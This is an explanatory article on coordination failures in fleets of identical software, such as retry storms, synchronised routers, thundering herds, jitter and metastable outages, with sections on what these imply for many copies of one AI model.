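# Coordination failures in large fleets of identical software, and what they imply for populations of AI copies

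## What is a coordination failure among identical components?

A coordination failure is a bad collective result that arises from how components interact, even though each component follows its own rules. The components may be people, firms, computers or AI systems. Large internet services are useful for studying such failures because they run on fleets, which are large groups of machines or processes that run the same program and do the same job. The machines in a fleet have no competing aims, and each usually does what its programmers intended, yet whole fleets sometimes fail together. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, publishes an account of each major disruption, and its *Post-Event Summaries* list eighteen from April 2011 to October 2025. These include outages with other causes, such as a total loss of power, but also some of the best-documented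 coordination failures in computing.

The same question now applies to AI agents. A developer can start many of them from a single language model, and how much they could achieve together depends partly on whether they interfere with one another.

### A small networked service

Suppose a supermarket chain has 1,200 tills, and each one looks up current prices on the same central computer once a minute. Each till is a client, a program that sends requests (messages asking for a piece of work), and the central computer is a server, a machine or program that answers them. Load is the rate at which requests arrive, and capacity is the rate at which the server can handle them. The average load here is 20 requests per second, one fifth of the server's capacity of 100.

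Sometimes an answer comes late or never. While a client waits, it holds memory and network connections, and if enough requests hang, the server can run out of these too. Engineers therefore set a timeout, the longest time a client will wait. After a timeout, the client usually retries, meaning it sends the same request again. This is sensible for a single client. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that many failures in these systems are partial or brief, so a second attempt often works.

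Choosing a timeout is difficult because a long one ties up resources, while a short one makes clients repeat requests that were about to succeed. The article describes a handful of timeouts at Amazon that appeared just after each software deployment. The limit was about 20 milliseconds, but the timer also covered setting up a new secure connection, which took longer than that by itself. This mismatch caused the timeouts even though neither machine had broken down.

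Real services have more parts than the supermarket, including a control plane and DNS. The control plane creates, configures and directs a service's machines, while other parts do the customers' work. DNS, the Domain Name System, is the internet's directory, which translates a server's name into the numerical address that clients connect to. If the directory has no address for a server, clients cannot reach it, even if the server is working properly.

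A language-model agent is a newer kind of component. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines it as a language model plus software that lets the model work in a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. An operator can run one agent design as many instances, each with its own context (the instructions and information it currently has to work with). Agents that run the same model are copies even if their instructions, memories and inputs differ, so copies can be less alike than tills, which all do one job.

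### Four ways to fail together

The tills can fail together just by acting at the same time. If all of them refresh in the first second of each minute, 1,200 requests arrive at once and the server needs twelve seconds to process them. The average load is still 20 requests per second, so a manager who looks only at averages would see no problem. Amazon's engineers found that customers often programmed their machines to send requests at regular intervals, and that these requests clustered in the first few seconds of a minute, or just after midnight for daily jobs.

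Identical components can also react to trouble in a way that makes it worse. Suppose each till waits three seconds for an answer, then sends its request again. In that time the server answers 300 tills, and the other 900 retry. If the server takes requests strictly in order of arrival and discards none, the 900 retries queue behind 900 old requests whose answers no till will use. Clearing the old requests takes nine seconds, so the retries time out too. A server with five times the capacity it needs on average is now failing every till still waiting for prices, although each till has done what a lone till should do when an answer is late. The Amazon Builders' Library article calls retries "selfish" because the client takes more of the server's time to raise its own chance of success. It adds that clients have almost no way to agree on how many retries would be right. Such overloads can outlast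 their cause, a pattern that Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, found much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

Coordination failures can occur without heavy load. Suppose two identical programs copy the chain's price list to the server, so that one can carry on if the other stops. One program reads Monday's list and then stalls. The other writes Tuesday's list. The first program then resumes and writes Monday's prices over Tuesday's. Both programs followed their instructions, but every till now charges the wrong amount because they updated the shared data in the wrong order. Programmers call this kind of defect a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which concurrent operations finish. The wrong order may occur so rarely that the defect goes unnoticed for years.

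Finally, the tills can carry the same defect. If their program cannot process the date 29 February, all 1,200 tills stop that morning. Even a till with its network cable unplugged stops, because the failure does not depend on overload or on one till affecting another. The CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which one faulty update to a security product disabled Windows computers around the world, was a failure of this kind.

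### Why a shared defect is a different problem

The 29 February case is a common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because they share the same defect, limit or input. The components need not interact. The idea is old in reliability engineering and was a particular concern in the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a list of generic safety issues, and NRC's *Item C-13* initially covered the failure of identical components under identical or nearly identical conditions. The item later expanded to include other multiple failures, such as sequences in which one failure causes the next. Engineers could not predict any of these failures with the single-failure criterion, the rule that a design must survive the loss of any one component.

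"Common mode failure" has more than one meaning even within Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The older entry, *common mode failure* (2014), requires a single event or cause behind the failures, which fits the tills. A newer entry, *common mode failures* (2024), requires only that different items fail in the same way, possibly from different causes. The IEC has a separate term, "common cause failures", for several failures with one cause among items that would otherwise count as independent. The two newer definitions, of common mode failures and common cause failures, both state that such failures make redundancy less effective. For example, fifty spare tills would not help a chain on 29 February if they ran the same program, because they would fail too.

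Running one component alone with the same input usually shows whether a failure is a shared defect or a coordination failure. A till with the date defect still stops on 29 February when it runs alone, but a lone till that refreshes in the first second of the minute, times out and retries does no harm. Engineers could therefore in principle find the date defect by testing one till thoroughly, but to find the pile-up at the server they have to examine how the tills behave together. To prevent it, they have to change the timing of requests, the limits on retries or the rules for writing shared data. An incident can also involve both kinds of failure, as when a shared defect stops a service and retries then keep it down.

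Researchers on AI agents make a similar distinction. Reid and colleagues describe two routes by which a group of agents can settle on the same wrong answer. On the "structural" route, the agents share a model or its training, so they make the same mistake separately. On the "dynamic" route, they read one another's answers and drift towards the apparent majority. An earlier report from the same institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), likewise attributes the weaknesses of a single-model group to the system's specification rather than to the agents' influence on each other. Even different models often make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

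The distinction matters for AI because greater capability may reduce one problem and worsen the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, defines miscoordination as the inability of agents to align their behaviour to achieve a clear, shared objective. It predicts that this problem will shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. If all agents want exactly the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in with it, since none has a motive to lie or deviate. The survey makes exceptions for split-second decisions and for settings where communication takes too many resources. These exceptions matter for fleets because thousands of machines may react within a second.

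That reasoning does not apply to shared errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence that errors become more correlated across many pairs of models as capability rises. It also reports an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who replicated an earlier one by Knight and Leveson. They had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 programs in three languages to one specification, and found substantial common-mode failure. These comparisons involve different models, so copies of one model should overlap in their errors at least as much, though this is an inference rather than a measurement.

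The exposure grows with the number of uses that rely on one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it. Reid and colleagues see no parallel in a workforce of employees who think independently, because they seldom all share the same blind spot.

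An argument that capable copies would coordinate well may be correct about timing, retries and shared data, but it doesn't address a defect that all the copies share. If one bug crashes every copy, that isn't evidence that the copies work together poorly.

### Friction, and why copies might seem free of it

In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz used "friction" to mean the many small difficulties that make real war different from war on paper, such as fog that keeps a report from reaching the general or rain that delays a battalion. He argued that an army, though it looks like a simple machine, consists of individuals who each bring their own friction, and even the least important of them can cause delay or disorder.

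Large organisations have something similar, and much of it comes from people. Clausewitz thought danger and bodily exertion might be the greatest causes of friction in war. In the chapter *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, he grouped both with information and friction in the narrower sense as parts of one "general friction". Software does not tire or fear for its life. Copies of one AI might also lack the rival aims that cause further trouble in human organisations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that two people rarely share exactly the same objectives: teammates both want to win, but each may also want to score the winning point. Designers can more easily give two AI agents precisely the same goal. However, agents have a common interest only if they rank the possible outcomes identically. Two agents that each want a prize for themselves have matching goals but are still rivals.

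Copies may also share conventions that agents trained differently would have to negotiate. The survey includes a small driving simulation with two GPT-3.5 language models, one trained on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters deliberately chose conflicting conventions, and the models are old, so the gap does not predict failure rates in real traffic. It does show that two agents with the same goal can fail because they learned different conventions, a problem that copies would largely avoid.

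Removing rivalry is not enough to remove coordination failure. The 1,200 tills have no aims or loyalties and never get tired, yet they can bring down a server five times larger than they need. This counts against the expectation that a population of copies would be nearly free of organisational friction, which assumes that friction comes mainly from rival aims and human weakness. Shulman gives a version of this expectation for copied software minds in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Some of Clausewitz's own examples also suggest that friction has other causes. Fog and rain are not weaknesses of the soldiers, and a copy, like a soldier, can receive a report too late.

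Unlike a till, which cannot consider what the other 1,199 are about to do, an intelligent copy can consider what the other copies will do, and this could change the outcome. Whether that ability would help depends on why these failures surprise people. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, describes behaviour that is hard to predict from the components, and expects unwanted behaviour of this kind to increase as software grows more complex and interconnected. The computer scientist Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, leans towards thinking that "emergent" here means only "unexpected", although he allows that in very complicated settings it may help to treat such failures as a separate kind. If they are merely unexpected, better foresight could prevent many of them. Foresight would help less where a copy knows the danger but lacks the time, or the current information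 about the others, to avoid it.

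## Why do independent machines start acting at the same moment?

Machines often act together because they follow a common signal, such as a clock reaching midnight. Removing the signal may not keep them apart, because machines that start at unrelated times can drift into step if each one's work slightly delays the others. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, argued that this happens in many networks. Suppose the supermarket chain switches on its 1,200 tills at random moments, so that their once-a-minute requests spread evenly over the minute. If each till's work slightly delays the others, the requests could still bunch together, even though no till has information about when the others act.

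### Routers that drifted into step

Routers pass data from one network to another. In the late 1980s, many routers told each other which routes were available by sending routing messages at fixed intervals. In 1988, Floyd and Jacobson of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California observed routers on the laboratory's network that each sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart after a failure, all of them were sending at the same time.

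The two researchers later found regular patterns of loss elsewhere. In May 1992 they sent runs of a thousand pings (small test packets that the destination sends back) from Berkeley to sites across the internet, at about one per second. Every run to Harvard or MIT lost at least 3 per cent of its pings, whatever the time of day, and the losses came at 90-second intervals. They occurred because the core routers of a New England academic network could not forward packets while processing large routing updates, which went out every 90 seconds. An audio broadcast of a workshop that December had gaps every 30 seconds, the default update interval of another routing protocol. Each gap lasted several seconds, and 50 to 85 per cent of the packets sent in that time were lost.

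These losses show that periodic updates did harm, but not that the updates were synchronised, because a router busy with one large update can also drop packets. In the conference version of their paper, Floyd and Jacobson (1993) repeated the network manager's report that synchronised updates had caused the New England losses. A year later they wrote that the connection was unclear and that there was no direct evidence for it. Their clearest observation of synchronisation is still the one from 1988.

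In a model built to explain how this could happen, every router repeats the same steps. When its timer runs out, a router prepares and sends its message, which takes a time *c*. If another router's message arrives meanwhile, it processes that message too, which takes another *c*. It resets its timer only after finishing all this work, and the new setting is an average period plus or minus a random amount of up to *r*. A message that arrives while the timer is running does not affect it. Routers therefore influence each other's timing only when their busy periods overlap, and then only by a fraction of a second.

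Two routers are enough to show the effect. This example uses the values in most of the paper's simulations, with *c* at 0.11 seconds and the period at 121 seconds, and leaves out the random part for now. Router A's timer runs out at 0 seconds and router B's at 0.05 seconds. A spends 0.11 seconds on its own message and 0.11 seconds on B's, so it resets its timer at 0.22 seconds. B starts processing A's message at 0 seconds, and its own message comes due before it finishes, so it also has 0.22 seconds of work and resets its timer at 0.22 seconds. The gap of 0.05 seconds has disappeared, and both timers next run out at 121.22 seconds.

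The pair now sends every 121.22 seconds and a lone router, C, every 121.11, so each round the pair sends 0.11 seconds later relative to C. If C's turn comes 11 seconds after the pair's, they meet after about a hundred rounds, or less than three and a half hours. All three then reset together, and their turn shifts 0.22 seconds later per round relative to any router that is still alone. For a cluster of ten, the shift is 0.99 seconds per round, so clusters meet other routers sooner as they grow.

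The random part of the timer can break up a cluster. After a joint reset, each router draws a slightly different waiting time. The router whose timer runs out first can leave the cluster if it finishes its message before another one arrives. In a cluster of *k* routers, the chance of this in any one round is (1 − *c*/2*r*)ᵏ. Floyd and Jacobson first set *r* to 0.1 seconds. By this formula, a pair then splits in about 20 per cent of rounds, a cluster of five loses a member in about 2 per cent, and a cluster of twenty loses one about once in nine million rounds. Large clusters are therefore far more stable than small ones, and they are also faster.

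In one simulation with these settings, twenty routers started at random times and were all sending together within 100,000 simulated seconds, a little over a day. A second run, identical except for its random numbers, stayed unsynchronised. Clusters of up to five routers formed, but each broke up before growing further.

### One more router

In the model, synchronisation sets in abruptly as the network grows, and near the threshold one added router can be enough to cause it. The estimated share of time that the routers spend synchronised jumps from almost none to almost all at about nine routers when *r* is 0.11 seconds, and at about 22 when *r* is 0.3 seconds. A larger network has smaller gaps between its routers' messages, so a cluster reaches the next router sooner, while the cluster's chance of breaking up depends only on its own size.

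Small tests are therefore unreliable. On these figures, even a test with eight routers could miss a problem that appears with nine. The exact thresholds are less certain than the jump itself. They come from a simplified mathematical version of the model, whose predicted times were two or three times as long as those in the simulations, and Floyd and Jacobson describe it as explanatory rather than predictive. They also chose the value of *c* without measuring it on real networks. However, they cite preliminary experiments by Treese in which computers on a shared network ran a similar procedure and synchronised.

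Routers are also more likely to stay synchronised if they have similar workloads. If four routers in a ring synchronise, each one processes its own message and two from its neighbours, so their cycles stay equal. In a star with one central router and four outer ones, the central router processes five messages and each outer router processes two, so their cycles differ in length and they soon stop being synchronised. Floyd and Jacobson thought the internet of their time was prone to synchronisation because most of its routers had a similar, small number of neighbours.

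The paper's main remedy is to add more randomness, by an amount that depends on the processing time. Over a wide range of settings, clusters break up quickly if the random variation either way (*r*) is at least ten times the processing time (*c*). In the simulated network, that means varying a 121-second period by up to 1.1 seconds either way, and a cluster of twenty then loses a member in more than a third of rounds. At the research centre Xerox PARC, where routers took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that preventing synchronisation would take at least one second of randomness. Their ten-times rule would give three seconds. For any settings, they suggested drawing each wait at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average period.

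Restarting each timer the moment it runs out, whatever else the router is doing, stops routers from influencing one another's timing. But if a power failure restarts all the routers at once, they start in step and stay that way. Randomness in the timers can break up a cluster however it began.

### Thundering herds

Synchronisation does most damage when the machines all need the same resource. Engineers call it a thundering herd when many clients act on one resource at the same moment and overload it. Most herds form much faster than the clusters of routers did, because an event or rule directly causes the clients to act at the same time.

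Scheduled jobs are the simplest case. Floyd and Jacobson mention users whose computers fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour, which produced hourly peaks in traffic. The users did not need to coordinate for this to happen, because "on the hour" is a natural choice for anyone setting up such a job. Amazon's engineers worked with customers whose requests clustered at the start of each minute to spread those requests out. According to the Amazon Builders' Library article, the service then did the same work with less server capacity, since it no longer needed enough machines to handle a few crowded seconds.

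Stored data can cause a burst of simultaneous requests when it expires. A cache keeps a copy of an answer so that a slower system does not have to produce it again, and it usually discards the copy after a fixed time. Suppose a shop's front page receives 1,000 requests per second and takes half a second to rebuild from the database. When the cached page expires, about 500 requests arrive before a new copy is ready. All 500 go to the database unless the programmers have arranged for only one request to rebuild the page. If the shop filled its whole cache at opening time with entries that last ten minutes, those entries will also expire together. Giving each entry a slightly different lifetime solves this second problem but does little for the single popular page.

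A server's recovery can also synchronize clients that were not synchronized before. Clients in the Sprite operating system checked with their file server every 30 seconds. In an early version, when the server came back after a failure, many clients started recovery together and timed out together, which Floyd and Jacobson say delayed recovery substantially. Similarly, during Google Cloud's outage of June 2025, a service's machines in one region restarted together and overloaded a database.

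Engineers often program clients to use backoff, waiting longer after each failed attempt before they retry. Backoff alone does not separate clients that failed at the same moment, because they all calculate the same waiting times. In a log from a Baeldung programming tutorial, four clients all retry in the same millisecond, wait about four seconds, and then do the same again.

### Adding jitter

The usual remedy is jitter, a random amount of time added to each client's wait so that clients don't all act together. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) connects it to Floyd and Jacobson's work and to other uses of randomness in engineering. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that when a system lacks the information to choose well, choosing at random stops it from systematically making the same mistake. For example, a till that doesn't know when the other tills will act can pick a random moment instead of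 a quiet one.

The best-known comparison of waiting schemes is a simulation in Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, published on AWS's architecture blog. Its clients all try to update shared data under optimistic concurrency control. Hackaday's *Jittery back off to speed up* (2018) explains that a client using this method does its work first, then checks for a collision before making the change permanent. If there is a collision, the client has to start again. Clients that stay in step can waste many attempts this way. With 100 clients and one success per round, they need 100 + 99 + 98 and so on down to 1, or 5,050 attempts, to complete 100 updates.

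Brooker compared ordinary exponential backoff, in which the wait doubles after each failure up to a limit, with three kinds of jitter. The table gives the rule for each and shows what would happen if 500 clients failed together when the doubled wait had reached eight seconds.

| Scheme | How long a client waits | When the 500 retries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | The full eight seconds | All at the same instant |
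| Equal jitter | Four seconds, plus a random time of up to four more | About 125 per second for four seconds |
| Full jitter | A random time between zero and eight seconds | About 63 per second for eight seconds |
| Decorrelated jitter | A random time between the shortest allowed wait and three times the client's previous wait, up to the limit | Depends on each client's previous wait |

Redisson's *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java* quotes Brooker, who called backoff without jitter "the clear loser" because it took more work and more time than the jittered schemes. Among those, he ranked equal jitter last because it took slightly more work than full jitter and much longer to finish. Tianpan.co's *The thundering herd behind your 429s* (2026), a later account of the same simulation, reports that exponential backoff alone barely reduced contention, since the retries still came in clusters,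 only further apart. The ranking applies to clients that compete for shared data, and other uses may favour a different scheme. Redisson, which makes client software for databases, uses equal jitter by default because full jitter can produce a wait close to zero, and a database that is still recovering may need a guaranteed pause.

Some widely used software still lacks jitter. According to a May 2023 update to Brooker's article, most of AWS's software development kits now support backoff with jitter. But Redisson examined the code of several rival clients and found that one, Lettuce, reconnects by default after a fixed series of waits that is the same on every machine. Machines at two unrelated companies can therefore try to reconnect at the same moments because their programmers accepted the same default.

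### What jitter costs and when it fails

AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* warns that longer intervals between retries can make the end user wait longer. Adding a random amount to each interval also makes individual waits harder to predict. This matters a good deal to a customer at a checkout, but little for a nightly backup.

Randomness also makes faults harder to trace, because an overload may never occur the same way twice. For scheduled work, Amazon's engineers therefore use a method that gives each machine its own fixed offset. The machines still act at different moments, but if some of them overload a service, they do it in a regular pattern that an engineer can recognise.

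Fixed offsets can also come from a plan for the whole network. In *Some Synchronization Issues in OSPF Routing*, Bouillard, Jard and Junier simulated 17 routers at the core of a German telecommunications network. OSPF routers normally refresh their information every 30 minutes. When they shortened the interval to 514 seconds, each burst of messages ran into the next and the queue at the busiest router kept growing. They proposed calculating a different starting delay for each router and reported that such delays help prevent the build-up. This can keep bursts apart more reliably than chance, but someone has to know the network's layout and recalculate the delays whenever the layout changes.

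Even with jitter, a herd can overload a server if the delays are too short. If the 1,200 tills all become ready at once and each adds a random delay of up to five seconds, the server receives about 240 requests per second but can handle only 100. Delays of up to a minute would reduce the load to 20 per second. A till's own situation isn't enough to determine the right range, which depends on how many other tills there are and how fast the server is.

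The random numbers also have to differ from machine to machine. Programs usually calculate them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Aerospike's *What is jitter* describes a report of this problem in Polly, a software library that handles retries. Clients that started from the same seed drew the same random waits and retried together, even though their code contained jitter.

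Finally, jitter moves work to another time without reducing it. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that backoff and jitter help with short overloads, which he takes to be about as long as clients are willing to wait, but help much less if the overload lasts and new clients keep arriving. For example, if a website has a million customers who each visit about once a day, telling one customer to wait has no effect on the next, who doesn't yet know the site is busy. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff between retries made almost no difference to the extra traffic from retries. It worked well for a small number of clients that each finished one request before starting another, because a client that waited also sent fewer new requests. Where the work is only postponed, the delayed retries form a hidden queue, which the service may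 have to clear before it can recover.

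## How does a brief fault become a lasting outage?

A brief fault becomes a lasting outage when the reaction to it creates enough extra work to keep the system overloaded after the fault has ended. Bronson and colleagues called this a metastable failure. Engineers already knew many cases under other names, such as retry storms, death spirals and persistent congestion. But Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that the cases looked so different that it was hard to see what they had in common. Brooker (2021), in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, thought Bronson and colleagues overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and hospital planners know similar problems. He still recommended their paper to anyone who builds or runs large systems.

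A service in this state can be very busy. Engineers distinguish throughput, the rate at which a service completes work, from goodput, the rate at which it completes work in time to be useful. Brooker describes a queue so long that every client times out before its answer arrives. The servers keep completing requests at full speed, so throughput is high, but goodput is zero because no client is still waiting for the answers.

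### A web application and its database

Bronson and colleagues use the example of a web application that queries a database. The database can answer 300 queries per second, and the application retries each failed query once. Suppose customers generate 280 queries per second. On an ordinary day the database keeps up, so hardly any queries fail or need to be retried.

Then the network between the two machines breaks for ten seconds. The 2,800 queries sent during that time fail, and the application retries them. When the network recovers, the database receives these retries on top of the usual 280 new queries per second. A queue forms, and soon every query waits longer than the application's timeout. The application now sends each query twice, for a total of 560 per second, almost double what the database can handle. The queue cannot shrink, so the next queries time out as well. An hour later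 the network is fine and customers are sending no more queries than usual, but the site is still down.

The network fault was the trigger. The failure continues because of a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, in which late answers cause retries, which lengthen the queue and make the next answers late. Repairing the network doesn't stop this loop, because it no longer depends on the fault. Bronson and colleagues therefore treat the loop as the root cause. Brooker agrees, since many triggers can start the same loop, and an engineer who fixes only the latest one leaves the system open to the next.

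At night, when the application makes 140 queries per second, the same fault would do far less harm. Even if every query fails and the application sends each one twice, the database receives only 280 per second, so it gradually clears the queue. Answers then start to arrive in time, and the retries stop.

The threshold depends on the server's capacity, *C*, and the number of retries after a failed request, *r*. In the worst case every attempt fails, so a customer load of *L* requests per second becomes *L*(1 + *r*) attempts per second. The server is sure to catch up if this is less than *C*, or equivalently if *L* is less than *C*/(1 + *r*). With a capacity of 300 queries per second and one retry, the limit is 150, the same threshold that Bronson and colleagues give.

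Below 150, the system is in the stable state and recovers by itself once the trigger ends. Between 150 and 300, it is in the vulnerable state, where it works normally until a large enough trigger pushes it into the metastable failure state. Above 300, the database has too much work even without retries. An operator can't easily tell the stable state from the vulnerable one, because on a quiet day the site has almost no errors in either.

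### How retries multiply

A request to a large service often passes through several programs. A phone app may call a web server, which calls an order service, which queries a database. An anonymous online programming guide, awesome-everything, credits Google's handbook on running large services with an example in which three layers each make up to four attempts. If the database fails, the order service queries it four times and then reports an error to the web server. The web server calls the order service four times in total, which results in 16 queries. The app also tries four times, so one tap on a phone leads to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries.

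No layer has made more than four attempts, which its programmers may have thought a modest number. But the attempts multiply across layers, because each layer treats an error from the one below as a new failure and tries again. The table shows the effect on a database that can answer 300 queries per second.

| Retry rule | Most queries per customer request | Load below which recovery is certain |
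|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 300 per second |
| One retry | 2 | 150 per second |
| Three retries | 4 | 75 per second |
| Three retries in each of three layers | 64 | About 5 per second |
| Unlimited retries | No limit | None |

Retries are easy to miscount because three retries mean four attempts. Nextpoint's summary of the Amazon Builders' Library article on retries gives 243 times the load for five layers with three retries each. That is 3⁵, the result for three attempts per layer. Three retries after a first attempt would give 4⁵, or 1,024 times the load.

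The usual advice is to retry in only one layer. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends that services low in the stack retry at most once and leave further retries to the services above them. If only the phone app retries, its four attempts cause four queries instead of 64. But each retry from the top repeats the work of every layer below, including work that succeeded the first time.

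Teams still have a reason to keep adding retries. Brooker points out that retries lower a team's daily error rate, because most failures are brief and the second attempt succeeds. Retries also lower the load at which the system becomes vulnerable, but the team won't see that in its weekly figures, so the change looks like an improvement until a small outage turns into a retry storm.

### Loops that need no retries

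Huang and colleagues studied public incident reports and extended the original account, which had focused on rising load. A trigger can add load, as when a celebrity posts a picture of a new baby, or reduce capacity, as when a rack of machines fails or programmers release inefficient code. The sustaining effect can also add load or reduce capacity. Either kind of trigger can lead to either kind of sustaining effect, and some incidents involve several triggers at once.

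A fault can add work without adding requests. In a Spotify outage in June 2013, the software wrote extra diagnostic records for each request that timed out, so requests took more work to handle just when the system could not keep up.

A loop that reduces capacity can be as simple as servers failing one after another. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that runs on several identical servers. If overload stops one, the others have to take over its share, which makes them more likely to fail too. For example, ten servers that can each handle 30 requests per second can handle a total load of 280. After one stops, the other nine can handle only 270. If a repaired server comes back while the rest are down, it receives the full load alone.

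A cache can also prolong an outage. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the two together can serve 3,000. In a look-aside cache, a common arrangement, the application checks the cache first. If the answer isn't there, the application asks the database and then stores the answer in the cache. If the cache loses its contents while the load is 3,000 requests per second, all of them go to the database, and most time out. A request that times out gives the application no answer to store, so the cache stays nearly empty and the database stays overloaded. This can happen even if no client retries.

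Huang and colleagues' general formula covers both kinds of loop. It divides the normal capacity by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the work, then by the largest factor by which it can shrink the capacity. The result is the safe load. Losing the cache cuts capacity to a tenth, so the safe load is 3,000/10 = 300 requests per second. The database can handle that much by itself, so a system that never exceeds the safe load hardly needs a cache.

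To test the cache loop, Huang and colleagues built a web application with a database of 34.6 million entries, deleted the most popular items from its cache and watched for an hour. At low loads the application recovered even after they emptied the whole cache, but at higher loads a smaller loss kept it down. A two-second timeout made the system less vulnerable than a one-second timeout, because more of the slow answers arrived in time for the application to store them. However, with a longer timeout, clients take longer to notice a real failure. The researchers counted any run that had not recovered within the hour as a metastable failure, though they expected a cache to refill eventually if even a few requests succeeded.

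Their most detailed case comes from Twitter, where some of them worked. The service had run for several years and was regularly stress-tested. Its programs used garbage collection, which periodically searches memory for data they no longer need and frees the space. During a test of peak load on a busy day, the queue of unfinished jobs grew. Each waiting job kept data in memory, so garbage collection took longer and left less processor time for the jobs. They finished more slowly, and the queue grew further.

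About 35 minutes after the peak, operators began to turn work away, and 23 minutes later they did so again. The load fell back to its pre-test level, but the share of successful requests kept dropping. After the second cut, the load was more than 20 per cent lower than shortly before the peak, but the queue was more than 50 per cent longer. The service recovered only when operators restarted it.

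Huang and colleagues could not prove from the Twitter data alone that garbage collection caused the slowdown, since a long queue and slow garbage collection might have had a common cause. They therefore wrote a small program with the same features and produced the loop under controlled conditions. More memory let the program withstand longer stalls and higher loads but didn't remove the danger. Similar incidents had happened many times at Twitter, and engineers had responded to each according to what they noticed, by speeding up other services, changing memory settings or adding servers.

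### A small difference in the trigger

Most overloads end when their trigger does. An overload becomes a metastable failure if, while the trigger lasts, the feedback loop grows strong enough to keep the load above capacity after the trigger is gone. Fixing the fault therefore ends the overload only if engineers do it before the loop reaches that point.

Huang and colleagues tested how a brief fault affects MongoDB, a widely used database, running on three servers. Their client sent about 6,200 requests per second, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. They then took away most of the main server's processing power for a few seconds.

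| Load (requests per second) | Processing power removed | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 per second and goodput fell to about 600, roughly a tenth of normal. The system was still failing when the experiment ended after 500 seconds, long after the server had regained full power. One more second of the same fault was enough to change the outcome, though the paper describes one run for each setting, so the exact boundary may vary.

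A team could avoid the problem by staying in the stable state, but this is expensive. One database cluster in Huang and colleagues' collection was using only 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity when a severe trigger hit, and it recovered without help once the trigger had gone. Few companies would want to leave 70 per cent or more of their capacity idle for years. Charapko, one of the researchers behind the original paper, argues in the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that avoiding the vulnerable state is impossible for some systems and inefficient for others. Operators therefore run vulnerable systems on purpose. According to Huang and colleagues, operators of a complex system make a best guess about how vulnerable to let it be.

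### Breaking the loop

Backoff, usually with jitter, is the gentlest remedy. It gives the server time to shorten its queue before the retries arrive, but it leaves *r* unchanged. If every attempt fails, a query still leads to 1 + *r* attempts, spread over a longer time. This fits Brooker's (2022) argument that backoff does little against a long overload.

Exponential backoff can prevent a lasting collapse when new requests alone stay below the server's capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a server that can handle 35 requests per time step, customers who send 30, and a program that retries every unanswered request every four steps without limit. A long enough surge in demand made goodput collapse permanently. The paper reports that exponential backoff eliminates this failure. As the waits grow, retries become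 rarer until the server has room to catch up. The apparent contradiction with his result disappears once new requests alone exceed capacity, because the server then can't catch up however long the program waits between retries. Real programs also usually cap the wait, and with a cap of one minute, 10,000 unanswered requests still produce about 167 retries per second.

Retry budgets limit the number of retries directly. Conference slides published by USENIX, a computing association, give the example of a client that limits retries to 10 per cent of the requests it sends. With this limit, the database from the earlier example would receive at most about 11 queries for every 10 from customers. Its safe load would rise from 150 to about 270 per second, which still isn't quite enough for a site with 280. If three layers each have such a budget, the extra queries multiply again and the safe load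 falls to about 220.

AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a different kind of budget, which AWS's software development kits use by default. Each client has a limited stock of tokens, called a token bucket. Every retry uses up some tokens and every success adds some back. In normal conditions a client almost always has enough tokens to retry, but during an outage there are few successes, so the tokens soon run out. A bucket that is full when the trouble starts still allows a burst of retries, which could be large if there are many clients. The budget also doesn't limit customers who get an error and reload the page, because the program counts each reload as a new request. And it doesn't help when the cause is an empty cache or slow garbage collection rather than retries.

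A circuit breaker goes further. When too many of a client's requests fail, it stops the client from sending any for a while, including first attempts. This can quickly relieve an overloaded server, but Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, warns that it may make partial outages worse. Suppose a service keeps its customers' data on ten machines and one fails. If the breaker trips when 10 per cent of requests fail, it also cuts off the 90 per cent of customers whose data is still available. Some engineers suggested to Brooker that the breaker should block only retries. He called this a nice approach but prefers the token bucket. Nextpoint reports that he also objects to circuit breakers because they switch the system into a different mode of operation, which is hard to test.

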